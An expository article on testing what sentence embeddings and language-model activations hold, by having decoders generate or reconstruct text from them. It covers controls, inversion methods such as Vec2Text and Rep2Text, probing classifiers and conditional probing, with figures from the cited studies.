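# Using generated text to test whether a learned representation holds meaning or copied wording

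## The question and the parts of the test

Conditioned generation tests what a neural network's internal representation of a text contains, and in particular whether it holds the text's meaning or mostly its wording. A language model writes new text that depends on the representation, and researchers examine the output. If the new text expresses the source's idea in words that suit a new setting, the representation seems to hold something abstract. If stray words from the source appear where they make no sense, the representation looks more like a copy. Either inference can be wrong because of how the parts of the test work.

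### Tokens, vectors, encoders and decoders

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, gives the example of "photoperiodism", a rare word that may be split into several tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, partly by using the vectors at other positions. An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position.

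Other networks produce a single vector for a whole sentence or passage, usually called a text embedding. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes it as a fixed-length vector, positioned so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. However, the training determines which texts count as similar. A model trained to bring paraphrases together will not necessarily put a question near its correct answer. Here, "representation" means either a text embedding or a set of activations.

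An encoder is a network that turns text into a vector, and a decoder is a network that turns a vector into text. They can be separate networks or two parts of the same one. For example, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding treats the layers of a language model below a chosen activation as the encoder and the layers above it as the decoder.

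It is hard to tell what a sentence vector holds by looking at its numbers. *Vec2Sent* (Kerscher and Eger, 2020) compares sentence encoders that produce between 300 and 4,800 numbers per sentence, and nobody has a key to what each number stands for. Noting which inputs make a given number large mostly fails to produce a key because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. Networks also seem to encode many concepts as directions in the whole space of activations, so that one concept is spread over many numbers. A person therefore needs a tool to read the vector. A decoder can do this in plain language, but a good part of its output comes from the decoder itself.

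### Wording, topic and idea

A vector made from the sentence "It rained all night and the river flooded the lower field" could hold the exact words in their order. It could hold correlates of the meaning, such as that the text is about weather, that the setting is rural, and that the news is bad. Or it could hold the idea, that long rain sent a river over low ground, in a form that lets a decoder restate it without any of the original words.

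Texts that share an idea nearly always share a topic too, so the two are easy to confuse. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) separated them using pairs of sentences that share almost all their words. Some pairs are paraphrases and others are not. A non-paraphrase pair might be "The storm delayed the train, not the bus" and "The storm delayed the bus, not the train." The score was the chance that a true paraphrase pair ranks above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Comparing ready-made sentence vectors typically gave 0.55 to 0.65. When a language model of 1.5 billion parameters or more processed both sentences together, a simple classifier on its activations reached 0.90 to 0.96, but it fell to chance when Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one. On pairs of questions from a different dataset, where duplicates tend to share a topic, a classifier given the two separate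 vectors did better, at 0.72 to 0.77.

Vectors that register a shared topic may barely distinguish a paraphrase from a scrambled version of the same words. Deng notes that the vectors may still contain this distinction, even if a reader can't easily extract it. More flexible readers, trained on 49,000 pairs, recovered part of it (0.68 to 0.87). A text decoder is also a flexible reader, which is one reason to try generation.

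Evidence suggests that language models can represent ideas separately from their wording. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) describes an experiment that averaged activations for one concept across prompts in several languages, then inserted the average into a new prompt. The average belongs to no single language, yet it raised the probability of the Chinese word for the concept. The experiment tested single concepts, and meaning is harder to separate from wording in whole sentences.

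A vector can hold wording, topic and idea all at once. For language-model activations this is more than a possibility. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard models of this type, with probability one, different prompts yield different activations at the last token. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from one layer's activations at all positions. The wording is thus recoverable in principle from every such model, including models that handle meaning very well, and finding surface form in a representation does not show that meaning is missing. What matters is whether there is also something that survives a change of words. (The theorem does not extend to every encoder. One that averages fixed word vectors gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same vector.)

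### Sampling text from a vector and a context

Call the vector *z*, the context *c* and the output *y*. The context is the text that the decoder has to continue, as distinct from the source text behind the vector. The decoder defines a probability for every possible output, written p(*y* | *z*, *c*), and the experimenter draws one or more outputs from it. Since the decoder writes token by token, the probability is a product:

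p(*y* | *z*, *c*) = p(*y*₁ | *z*, *c*) × p(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *z*, *c*) × p(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *z*, *c*) × …

Each token the decoder writes depends on the vector, the context and the tokens already written, so a chance choice early on can shape the rest of the output.

A word in the output can come from four places:

- the vector, which is what the experimenter wants to learn about;
- the context, which may contain the word or make it nearly inevitable;
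- the language prior, meaning what the decoder would write anyway because of its own training;
- chance, because the decoder picks at random among likely words.

The language prior can be strong enough to account for all of a system's apparent success. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, examined systems that are supposed to turn electrical recordings of the brain into the sentence a person is reading. For a lukewarm film review, one system wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." A copy trained and tested on random numbers instead of brain signals wrote an equally fluent sentence about a man's university degree. The share of output words that also occur in the correct sentence was 13.7% with brain signals and 14.2% with random numbers.

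The same study shows the effect of the context. Earlier evaluations had given the decoder the correct preceding word at every step, which is called teacher forcing. This raised the score to 39.3% with real signals and 39.7% with noise, so the gain came from the words the evaluators had supplied.

Chance is the easiest of the four to deal with. Experimenters can sample many outputs from the same vector and see what recurs. They can also have the decoder always choose the most likely word, but then they see only one of its possible outputs.

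### Three outcomes, with one sentence about rain

Suppose an encoder has turned the sentence about the flooded field into a vector. The context is the opening of a business letter: "Dear Ms Hall, Thank you for your order of 3 March. We are writing to let you know that". Here are three invented continuations.

An example of a restatement is "severe weather has put part of our site under water, and delivery will be a week late." It keeps the idea and is still a letter, but uses none of the source's content words.

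An example of *word leakage* is "your invoice for the river is now with our lower field office." The sentence is grammatical, but nothing in the letter or in the idea of a flood requires "river" or "lower field".

The grammar breaks when source words appear in a sentence where they don't fit, as in "your order rained all night and the flooded will be with you on Friday."

The restatement does not prove that the vector holds abstract meaning, nor do the other two prove that it holds copied wording. Firms often blame the weather for late deliveries, so the language prior could have produced the first letter without the vector. The vector might also hold only the topic, weather, with the decoder filling in the rest. A less obvious possibility is that the vector holds only the source words, and the decoder, which can produce fluent English, recovers and rewords them. The restatement would still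 be real, but the abstraction would happen in the decoder rather than in the vector.

Source words that leak into the generated text are better evidence that the vector holds wording, at least when they are as specific as "lower field". They don't show whether the vector also holds the idea, because a decoder trained mainly to reproduce sources may favour source words even when the vector holds both.

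Broken grammar is the weakest of the three signs, because a bad fit between vector and decoder can cause it whatever the vector holds. Barez and colleagues warn that inserting an outside vector into a language model can push it into a state unlike anything in its training, which degrades the decoding. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) translated activations from a small language model into the format of a larger one. The translated vectors closely matched the larger model's own in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). But when they replaced the larger model's own vectors, the share of its outputs containing the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%, and correcting their length raised it only to 0.8%. Inserting the larger model's own activations in the same way left the share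 at 8.8%, so the insertion method did not cause the drop.

A decoder without suitable training fails in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that a plain copy of a language model wrote nonsense when given one of the model's own activations as input, because it had never been trained on such input. A decoder may also be poor at English in general, so bad grammar should be attributed to the vector only after checking that the same decoder writes well from ordinary vectors in ordinary contexts.

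### Controls

Zhang and Xin designed their controls so that each one isolates a single rival explanation. The same rule works well for conditioned generation.

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched vector | Keeps the context, takes the vector from an unrelated text | Output that any ordinary vector would have produced in this context |
| No vector | Gives the decoder the context alone, or zeros or noise instead of the vector | Output that context and language prior produce by themselves |
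| Paraphrased source | Encodes a rewording of the source | Output that depends on the source's particular words |
| Changed context | Decodes the same vector in a different setting | Output that suits one context by luck, or that repeats the source whatever the context |
| Text-only baseline | Gives a language model the source text instead of the vector | The assumption that success needs anything beyond the source text |

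In the rain example, the mismatched vector might come from a sentence about a football match. If the letter still gives severe weather as the cause, the flood in the first letter is not evidence that the right vector holds the meaning. We can also compute log p(*y* | *z*, *c*) − log p(*y* | *z*′, *c*), where *z*′ is the mismatched vector. This measures how much more probable the output is with the right vector than with the wrong one, and a value near zero means the choice of vector made little difference to that output. The unrelated text should be similar to the source in length and style, or the comparison will partly measure the effects of length and style.

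Removing the vector is a less clean control than substituting a mismatched one, because a decoder that has always had a vector in training may break down without one. In Zhang and Xin's experiment, a vector of zeros harmed the output about as much as the badly translated vectors did. Poor output under this control may therefore reflect an abnormal input, whereas a mismatched vector is at least a normal one. Good output is strong evidence that the text does not depend on the vector, as the brain-signal systems show. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the noise comparison with eight models on the field's standard dataset and again could not tell real signals from noise. They then collected recordings in which people repeated the same sentences over several days, and scored the match between signal vectors and text vectors instead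 of generated words. Real signals clearly beat noise on that test, which shows that the control can give a positive result. For one of the models, the correlation was about 0.17 with real signals and 0.06 with noise.

Paraphrasing the source removes the original words but keeps the topic, so a vector that holds only "weather, bad news" could pass the test. A complementary test uses a source with the same words but a different meaning, like Deng's pairs, for which the output ought to change. The experiment with BigVAE, a text autoencoder, mainly changes the context instead of the source, by having the decoder continue different passages from the same sentence vector.

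The text-only baseline most directly addresses the suspicion that the decoder does the rewording. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this baseline to models that answer questions about another model's activations. On a common set of factual questions, a language model given only the input text did at least as well as those models on average. If the text alone can explain a success, that success does not show that the vector holds meaning in any form other than recoverable text.

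### How this differs from a probing classifier

The older and more common way to examine a vector is a probing classifier, or probe. The experimenter collects many vectors, labels each with a property of its source, such as past or present tense, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector. High accuracy on new examples means the property is decodable. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that any further conclusion from good or poor accuracy is less obvious than people often assume. A classifier can reach high accuracy through its own capacity to learn, so careful experimenters train a second one on random labels and report the difference in accuracy, or compare the vector with a baseline built from the words alone.

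A probe identifies only the property it was trained on. A weather probe would return "weather" for the rain sentence and nothing about the river or the field. Kerscher and Eger proposed generation as an alternative partly because someone has to design each probing task by hand, most tasks need labelled data or extra software, and there is no settled rule for how much training data or which classifier to use. A decoder needs no list of properties in advance, and its output can contain information nobody thought to test for. The drawback is that a decoder uses everything it has learned about English, while a small probe adds little knowledge of its own.

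Neither method by itself shows that the original network uses what the experimenter finds. Harding says that a network represents a property only if it carries information about the property, uses that information in its task, and can get the property wrong. If a separately trained decoder restates the flood in a business letter and the controls hold, the experimenter has learned that a decoder can extract the information from the vector. To find out whether the encoder's own network relies on that information, the experimenter has to change the vector and observe what that network does.

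## Recovering a sentence from its vector

The simplest use of a decoder is autoencoding, which means training it to reproduce a text from its vector alone. Scoring is easy because there is only one right answer. But it can lead researchers to assume that the more of a sentence the decoder recovers, the better the vector represents it.

### Vec2Sent

In 2020 Kerscher and Eger compared nine existing sentence encoders in this way and called the method Vec2Sent. Five of the encoders combine ready-made word vectors in simple ways, the simplest being to average the vectors of all the words. The other four are trained networks, including InferSent, which was trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, LASER, which comes from machine translation, and SBERT, which adapts the pretrained language model BERT to the same kind of inference task as InferSent.

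For each encoder, Kerscher and Eger trained a recurrent decoder, a network that keeps a running summary of what it has written. The decoder received the sentence vector again at every step. It learned from 1.4 million news sentences from 2007, and the test used 10,000 sentences from 2008, none longer than 15 tokens. Three of the measures matter here:

- Id is the share of sentences that the decoder reproduces exactly.
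- PERM is the share for which it finds exactly the right words, in any order.
- Id/PERM is the first divided by the second. Of the outputs with the right words, it gives the share that also have the right order.

With averaged word vectors, the decoder found the right words for 4,322 of the 10,000 sentences, so PERM is 43.2%. It also put the words in the right order for 1,518 of those 4,322, so Id is 15.2%. Id/PERM is 1,518 ÷ 4,322, or 35%.

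| Encoder | Right words, any order | Exact sentence | Id/PERM | Rank on Id | Rank on practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 4,322 | 1,518 | 35% | 5 | 7 |
| InferSent | 2,321 | 2,119 | 91% | 1 | 3 |
| SBERT | 345 | 327 | 95% | 7 | 1 |

An average contains no word order, so the decoder must have worked out the order of the 1,518 sentences in that 35% from its own knowledge of English. Even an exact recovery can therefore depend a good deal on the language prior.

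Kerscher and Eger then checked whether these measures predict how useful an encoder is. They ranked the encoders on 14 downstream tasks that use sentence vectors, such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether two sentences are paraphrases. They compared those rankings with the ranking by each measure, using a rank correlation (1 is full agreement, 0 is no relation). The average correlation across the tasks was 0.69 for Id/PERM, 0.59 for Id, and only 0.23 for a word content probe, which tests for specific words in the vector. PERM was also a weak predictor. An encoder's usefulness seems to depend less on storing the words than on storing them in a usable order.

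These figures are rough because, with nine encoders, a change in one encoder's rank can noticeably change a correlation. The choice of recurrent decoder seems to matter little, though. A simpler decoder, and one trained on only 200,000 sentences, ranked the encoders similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97.

### Keeping the words and keeping the meaning

One test sentence reads, "the point is," stoller adds, "i'm not sure." The decoder, given the average of its word vectors, wrote "i'm sure, it is the point," stoller adds. The output keeps nearly all the words, even the rare surname, but it drops "not", so the speaker now sounds confident instead of doubtful.

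From the SBERT vector, the decoder generated "well, i don't know, it's my question," attributed to someone whose name begins "steinbre". The output keeps few of the original words, but it is still a quotation from an unsure speaker. Kerscher and Eger judge it closer in meaning than the output from averaged vectors, which seems fair. However, this is only one example, and news articles often quote people who are unsure. Kerscher and Eger report no mismatched-vector control, so part of the resemblance may come from the decoder's training on news text.

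SBERT came first on the downstream tasks but seventh of nine on Id. Kerscher and Eger call the reason unclear, but suggest that the token vectors SBERT averages already mix in information from neighbouring words, which may make the text harder to reconstruct, and that SBERT's training on inference may add to the difficulty. Inference training can't be the whole explanation, because InferSent had it too and came first on Id. Vector length doesn't fully explain the result either. InferSent's vectors are four times as long as SBERT's, but LASER's are the same length as SBERT's and LASER came third.

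A classifier does not need surnames or exact verbs to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, so an encoder can lose both and still do well if it makes the relevant distinctions easy to read. Averaged word vectors show the opposite pattern, ranking first on PERM but seventh on the downstream tasks. Across encoders, better recovery is only loosely associated with a better representation, and it is no guide to whether a particular encoder captures meaning well.

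SBERT's high Id/PERM, the second best of the nine, suggests that its vectors hold word order. But that ratio is based on 345 sentences, which are probably the easiest ones. The low Id score could also mean that the SBERT vectors held the words but the decoder failed to recover them.

### How much a weak decoder misses

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that many short passages can be recovered exactly from their vectors. The passages were 32 tokens long, and the vectors came from GTR-base, an encoder made for search. A decoder that wrote its guess without revising it recovered none of the passages exactly. The paper's method, Vec2Text, revises the guess repeatedly. In each round, it encodes the current guess with GTR-base, and a second network rewrites the guess using its text, its vector, the target vector and the difference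 between the two vectors. After 50 rounds, the method recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, or 92% when it also carried several candidate texts from round to round.

The vectors were the same throughout, so the first decoder's failure did not show that they lacked information. SBERT's vectors may still lack the words that weren't recovered, but a low recovery score is weak evidence that they do. Longer passages are still harder to recover. With an OpenAI encoder, Vec2Text recovered 60.9% of passages of about 32 tokens and 8% of passages of about 81 tokens.

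In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (November 2026) applied Vec2Text to newer commercial encoders, with at most five rounds of correction and texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 24.5% of a set of instructions from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring capitalization. They also had a language model reword each instruction without changing its meaning, then encoded the new versions and recovered 19.8% of them in their new wording. A vector that held only the shared meaning would have given the decoder no way to choose the right wording, so these vectors hold information about wording.

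Elaasar and Lopes ran no test with shuffled vectors, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the vector's contribution from that of the language prior. This is a minor worry for exact matches, because a decoder with no information from the vector would very rarely guess a whole sentence. It matters more for stock phrases. The method recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, and they point out that repetitive forms such as "What are the symptoms of" may have helped.

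### Rep2Text: text from a single activation

A text embedding is meant to summarise a text, whereas an activation inside a language model helps predict the next token. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the input a decoder can recover from one such activation, taken at the last token. In these models, a position cannot draw on later ones, so only the last position can hold information about the whole text.

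Rep2Text trains a small network, the adapter, to convert the activation into a short series of vectors in the format the decoder normally uses for input tokens. A 16-token passage gets 16 vectors. The decoder is an ordinary language model that stays unchanged in the main experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained the adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and tested it on 1,000 others.

On 16-token passages, Rep2Text recovered roughly half of the words. ROUGE-1, which measures shared words, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models involved. A language model rated how well the output preserved the topic at 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1. One source passage introduces the submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for best foreign language film, "18 films, all from different countries". The output has the 80th awards and "14 films, from 14 different countries". As with Stoller, the output has the right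 kind of item in the right place but gets the particular item wrong.

Zhao and colleagues trained the system in three ways to test the role of the language prior. All three used activations from Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and a smaller Llama model as the decoder. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest series of words they share in the same order, and BERTScore compares them using vectors from another language model.

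| Text the system learned to write | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the activation (paired) | 0.474 | 0.782 |
| The source with its words reversed | 0.410 | 0.738 |
| An unrelated text (random) | 0.076 | 0.396 |

With random pairs, the activation carries no information about the text to be written, so the system can learn only what Wikipedia passages are generally like. Its score of 0.076 is an estimate of what the language prior achieves alone, and is far below the 0.474 achieved with matched pairs. This control differs somewhat from giving a working decoder the wrong vector, but both test whether the output comes from the language prior rather than the vector.

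In the reversed condition, the score fell by only 0.064, even though a language model would hardly ever produce backwards English unprompted and so gets much less help from familiar phrases. Most of the recovered words must therefore come from the activation rather than the language prior. But a decoder could also write the words backwards from a bare list of them with their positions, so this control doesn't show whether the activation holds meaning or copied wording.

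As passages get longer, the reconstructions lose the original wording faster than the topic. When Llama 3.1 8B both produced the activations and decoded them, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.62 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64, while the topic score fell from 0.93 to 0.82. With a smaller Llama model and 256 tokens, ROUGE-1 was 0.30 and the topic score 0.68, but the score for shared word pairs was only 0.07. The random control covers only 16-token passages, and longer texts share more common words by chance, so it is hard to judge how much the activation contributed at 256 tokens.

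When the decoded text has a high topic score, the activation may hold either an abstract summary that keeps the meaning without the wording, or a damaged copy of the original text. The score can't distinguish the two, because a fluent decoder could write a passage on the right subject from a few surviving keywords.

The size of the decoder made little difference. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters recovered text from Mistral's activations about as well as a Qwen model with 72 billion (ROUGE-1 of 0.52 and 0.51). If most of the recovered text came from the decoder's general knowledge, we would expect the larger model to score clearly higher.

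Zhao and colleagues also trained Vec2Text on the same activations. On Wikipedia it performed almost as well as Rep2Text, although the rounds of correction that had worked so well on text embeddings did not improve its results. On summaries of clinical notes, which were unlike anything in the training data, its first stage scored a ROUGE-1 of 0.14, compared with 0.37 for Rep2Text. For a note about a 35-year-old woman with heavy periods and fatigue, it produced "He was born in New York City and died in New York City". The decoder fell back on typical Wikipedia text when it couldn't recover the note's content from the vector.

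One position's activation yields half the words. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the activations at every position allow exact recovery. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2, an older language model. Their method searches, one position at a time, for the token that makes GPT-2 produce the observed activation, so it needs no trained decoder. Most of its errors involved frequent function words, which a language model could easily guess, so the method is not filling gaps with a language prior. It recovered content words almost perfectly.

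### Vectors made to reproduce a text

In all the experiments so far, an encoder network computed the vector from the text. Researchers can also find a vector without an encoder. They freeze a language model, start from a random vector and adjust its numbers step by step until the model, given that vector, writes one chosen text. If this works for every text, a vector needs few special properties to reproduce a text exactly.

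Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, recovered sentences from vectors using a recurrent language model trained on news. With a vector of 4,096 numbers, the largest model reproduced 100 unseen sentences almost perfectly. The method also worked for many short sequences of randomly drawn tokens, though recovery dropped quickly beyond 25 tokens. Subramani and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't fully explain their results, because the method recovered real sentences better than random sequences. That is right, but the advantage may come from the language model, which assigns real sentences higher probability even without the vector, rather than from any meaning in the vector.

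Later work put numbers on this. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, found that one vector could make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book, with at least 99% of the tokens correct. For random words the limit was 792 tokens. They then subtracted the model's own contribution, by computing

log p(text | vector) − log p(text),

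the amount by which the vector makes the text more probable. At these limits the average gain was 4,866 for books and 4,541 for random words, on the same logarithmic scale. The vector supplies nearly the same amount of information in both cases. The book passage can be twice as long mainly because the model needs less help per token to write it. What decides whether a text fits is how surprising the model finds it, and random words fit as well as their unpredictability allows, although together they mean nothing.

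Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, produced the same kind of vector by a different method. For each text, they added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained only that token's vector. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 passages in their three main test sets exactly, including some longer than 200 tokens. Yet without further training, they could not use the stored information for anything except reproducing the text, so the vector works more like a trigger for one particular output than a record of what the text says. They suspect that fine-tuning could teach a model to answer questions from such vectors.

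The positions of these vectors also suggest that the space doesn't organise texts by meaning. If it did, two vectors for the same text should lie close together, and a point between them should give the same text or something similar. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) report that, for the single vectors of Kuratov and colleagues, different random starting values often lead to distant vectors for the same text. Points on the straight line between those vectors reproduce the text very poorly.

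Mezentsev and Oseledets also offer the best evidence that the vectors hold more than wording. They used two trained vectors and had the model produce the whole text in a single pass, so it could not build on words it had already written. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced natural texts of up to 724 tokens and random ones of up to 512. The researchers take this difference as a sign that the vectors encode something at a higher level than the tokens. In this setting, different vectors for the same text also formed connected regions. Natural text may allow a more abstract code, but the model also reproduced 512 random tokens, which have no higher-level content to encode.

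None of this shows that ordinary encoders fail to organise meaning. There are hints that they do. Kerscher and Eger took the vector for "he visits italy", subtracted the one for "he eats pizza" and added the one for "she drinks wine". From the QuickThought version of the result, the decoder wrote "she visits france". Nobody had encoded that sentence, and France appears in none of the three inputs. From averaged word vectors the decoder wrote only "rate is". These are a few selected examples without controls, but they test how vectors relate to one another, which exact recovery leaves out. (Variational autoencoders build some of this regularity into the training.)

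### What exact recovery proves

If a decoder recovers a specific, unpredictable sentence, and only from the right vector, then that vector contains the information in the sentence. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) goes further and defines representation as recoverability. An activation *h* represents a signal *s* if a chosen readout procedure π recovers *s* from *h*, written π(*h*) = *s*. Many different activations can then represent the same text. Onoo and colleagues added noise to BERT's activations and searched for the text whose own activations came closest. In the lower layers, they recovered the text almost perfectly even when the noisy activations were at a correlation distance of 0.7 from the originals, where 0 means perfectly correlated and 1 means uncorrelated. GPT-2's activations tolerated much less noise.

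The definition is useful for asking what information is available, and it shows that the answer depends on the procedure. One-step decoding of a GTR-base vector almost never returns the source, while Vec2Text usually does. But the definition is a weak test of meaning. By this standard, a memory token represents its passage perfectly, even though Sastre and Rosá could only use it to reproduce that passage. Harding's stricter account also requires the network to use the information in its task, so it would exclude a memory token that serves only to reproduce its text.

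Morris and colleagues added random noise to text embeddings and measured the quality of both the search results and the text recovered by Vec2Text. At one level of noise, search quality fell by about 2%, while the score for recovered wording fell by 87%. A decoder trained on noisy vectors might have recovered more. Even so, search evidently relied on broad features of the vector that survived the noise, and hardly at all on the fine detail that Vec2Text had used to recover the exact words.

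A language model's later layers may use all of the wording that can be recovered from its activations, a small part of it, or only something computed from it. When the wording is recoverable, a system that describes activations in English could also succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from that.

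## Measuring what a vector adds beyond the words themselves

A network computes its vectors from a text, so they can't add information about the text, only make some of it easier to extract. This makes a high probe score hard to interpret, because the words alone may be enough to produce it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, trained linear classifiers to identify a word's part of speech from the vectors of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Before the first layer, a word's vector does not depend on the words around it, yet a classifier given only that vector was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 97.6% after four layers. Most of the second score therefore comes from information about individual words, such as the fact that "river" is nearly always a noun.

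### Usable information and conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can understate what a vector adds. Suppose a vector records only whether an ambiguous word such as "book" is a noun or a verb in its sentence. Few words are ambiguous, so a classifier given only this vector would do worse than a baseline given the word itself. The difference would be negative, even though the vector contains the information the baseline lacks.

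Hewitt and colleagues instead train one classifier on the baseline vector and another on the baseline and the studied vector side by side. The difference in their performance estimates how much usable information the studied vector adds. An encrypted letter contains as much information about its topic as the original, but a simple classifier can't use that information until the letter is decrypted. The amount of usable information therefore depends on the kind of classifier, which the experimenter has to choose in advance. Hewitt and colleagues use linear classifiers.

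Call the property to predict *t*, the baseline vector *b* and the studied vector *z*. H(*t* | *b*) is the uncertainty about *t* that remains for the best permitted reader of *b*, measured as the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer. Then:

usable information in *z* beyond *b* = H(*t* | *b*) − H(*t* | *b*, *z*)

For parts of speech in RoBERTa, the two ways of subtracting give these results, in bits:

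| Layer | Separate classifiers | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.336 − 0.117 = 0.219 | 0.335 − 0.109 = 0.226 |
| 12 | 0.336 − 0.161 = 0.175 | 0.335 − 0.116 = 0.219 |

The gain has shrunk by a fifth at the last layer under the first method, but hardly at all under the second. The last layer has lost some of the information carried by the word alone, but has kept what the network worked out from the rest of the sentence. So a vector can become worse at identifying its words without losing the information that took some processing to obtain. This result isn't general, since conditioning on the baseline didn't change the pattern across layers for sentiment or for the names of people and places.

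The choice of reader matters for generation too. A large language model can extract nearly anything from plain text, so the vector will often seem to add nothing when such a model is the reader. Text-only baselines for models that describe activations have the same problem.

### Reconstruction probing

Kim, Khilnani and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstruction Probing*, did without a trained classifier. They studied BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which learned by filling in blanked-out words, and used that ability as the readout. With the sentence "Buddy chased the cat", the procedure is:

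1. The model reads the whole sentence, and the experimenters save its activations at "Buddy" from every layer.
2. The model reads "Buddy" followed by three blanks. At each layer, the experimenters replace the activation at "Buddy" with the saved one.
3. They record the probability that the model gives to "chased" in the first blank.

The blanks can learn about the missing words only through the saved activations. For the baseline, the model gets nothing but blanks, without even their positions, so its guesses reflect little more than how common each word is. If *p* is the probability with the saved activations and *q* the baseline probability, the gain is a difference of log odds:

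gain = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

When both probabilities are small, this is nearly the same as ln *p* − ln *q*. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| What the model receives | Probability of "chased" | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks only | 0.001 | 0 |
| The word "Buddy" and the positions | 0.015 | 2.72 |
| "Buddy" with activations from the full sentence | 0.020 | 3.01 |

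The middle row is a second, stricter baseline. Knowing that the sentence begins with "Buddy" accounts for 2.72 of the full gain of 3.01, and reading the rest of the sentence adds only 0.29. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence that the activation at "Buddy" holds information about its neighbours.

The real results were similar. Over 10,000 sentences, the saved activations raised the probability of neighbouring words, most of all those close by or grammatically connected. But the exact word was among the model's ten best guesses only 22.1% of the time in BERT, 7.9% in RoBERTa and 8.2% in DistilBERT. Kim and colleagues infer that the activations encode something more abstract than the identities of the neighbouring words.

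The stricter baseline weakens that inference. Compared with the plain word and its position, the saved activations helped BERT slightly in some cases but generally made no difference or did harm in RoBERTa and DistilBERT. "Prix" predicts "grand" better on its own than with activations from the full sentence. Many of the clearest improvements in BERT and DistilBERT were trivial, such as recovering the apostrophe in "wasn't" from the "t". Kim and colleagues warn that replacing activations may have disturbed the models, so the low recovery rates are poor evidence of abstraction.

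### Who did what to whom

Another way to deal with the baseline is to build a dataset on which it fails, since regularities in ordinary text can raise its score. *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which averaged word vectors scored 70% on a test of word order, where chance is 50%. Averaging discards word order, so the score must have come from the order those words usually take in English.

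Ettinger and colleagues generated sentences in which any of the nouns could plausibly do any of the actions. The professor does the helping in both "the professor helped the student" and "the student that the professor helped was sleeping", although the constructions differ. Given a sentence vector, a noun and a verb, a small classifier had to decide whether the noun was the verb's agent, the one performing the action. The test used only noun-verb pairs absent from the training data. In a second task, the classifier had to decide which of two verbs was negated, with adverbs placed between "not" and the verb. Averaged word vectors served as a check on the data, since a score well above 50% would have meant that the classifier could get the answer from the words alone.

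These are the accuracies for four of the five encoders, in per cent:

| Encoder | Do both words occur? | Does the noun come first? | Is the noun the agent? | Is the verb negated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 97.1 | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Autoencoder | 79.8 | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought | 88.1 | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| InferSent | 70.1 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The encoders appear to succeed on negation, but Ettinger and colleagues point out that a network could get most of these items right by attaching "not" to the next verb. The agent task has no such shortcut, and no encoder scored above 64% on it. InferSent was at chance, although a version of it came first for exact recovery in the Vec2Sent experiment. An exactly recovered sentence shows who did what, so the classifier may have missed information that was in the vector. Or the decoder may have supplied that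 information itself, since news sentences often have an obvious agent and a decoder can use its knowledge of English to put the nouns in the right places.

Newer models are not clearly better on this test. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined BERT, GPT-2 and two models with seven and eight billion parameters. In all four, the vector for "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to the vector for "the author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "the author was saved by the lawyer". People judged the passive sentence, which has the same meaning as the original, to be more similar to it.

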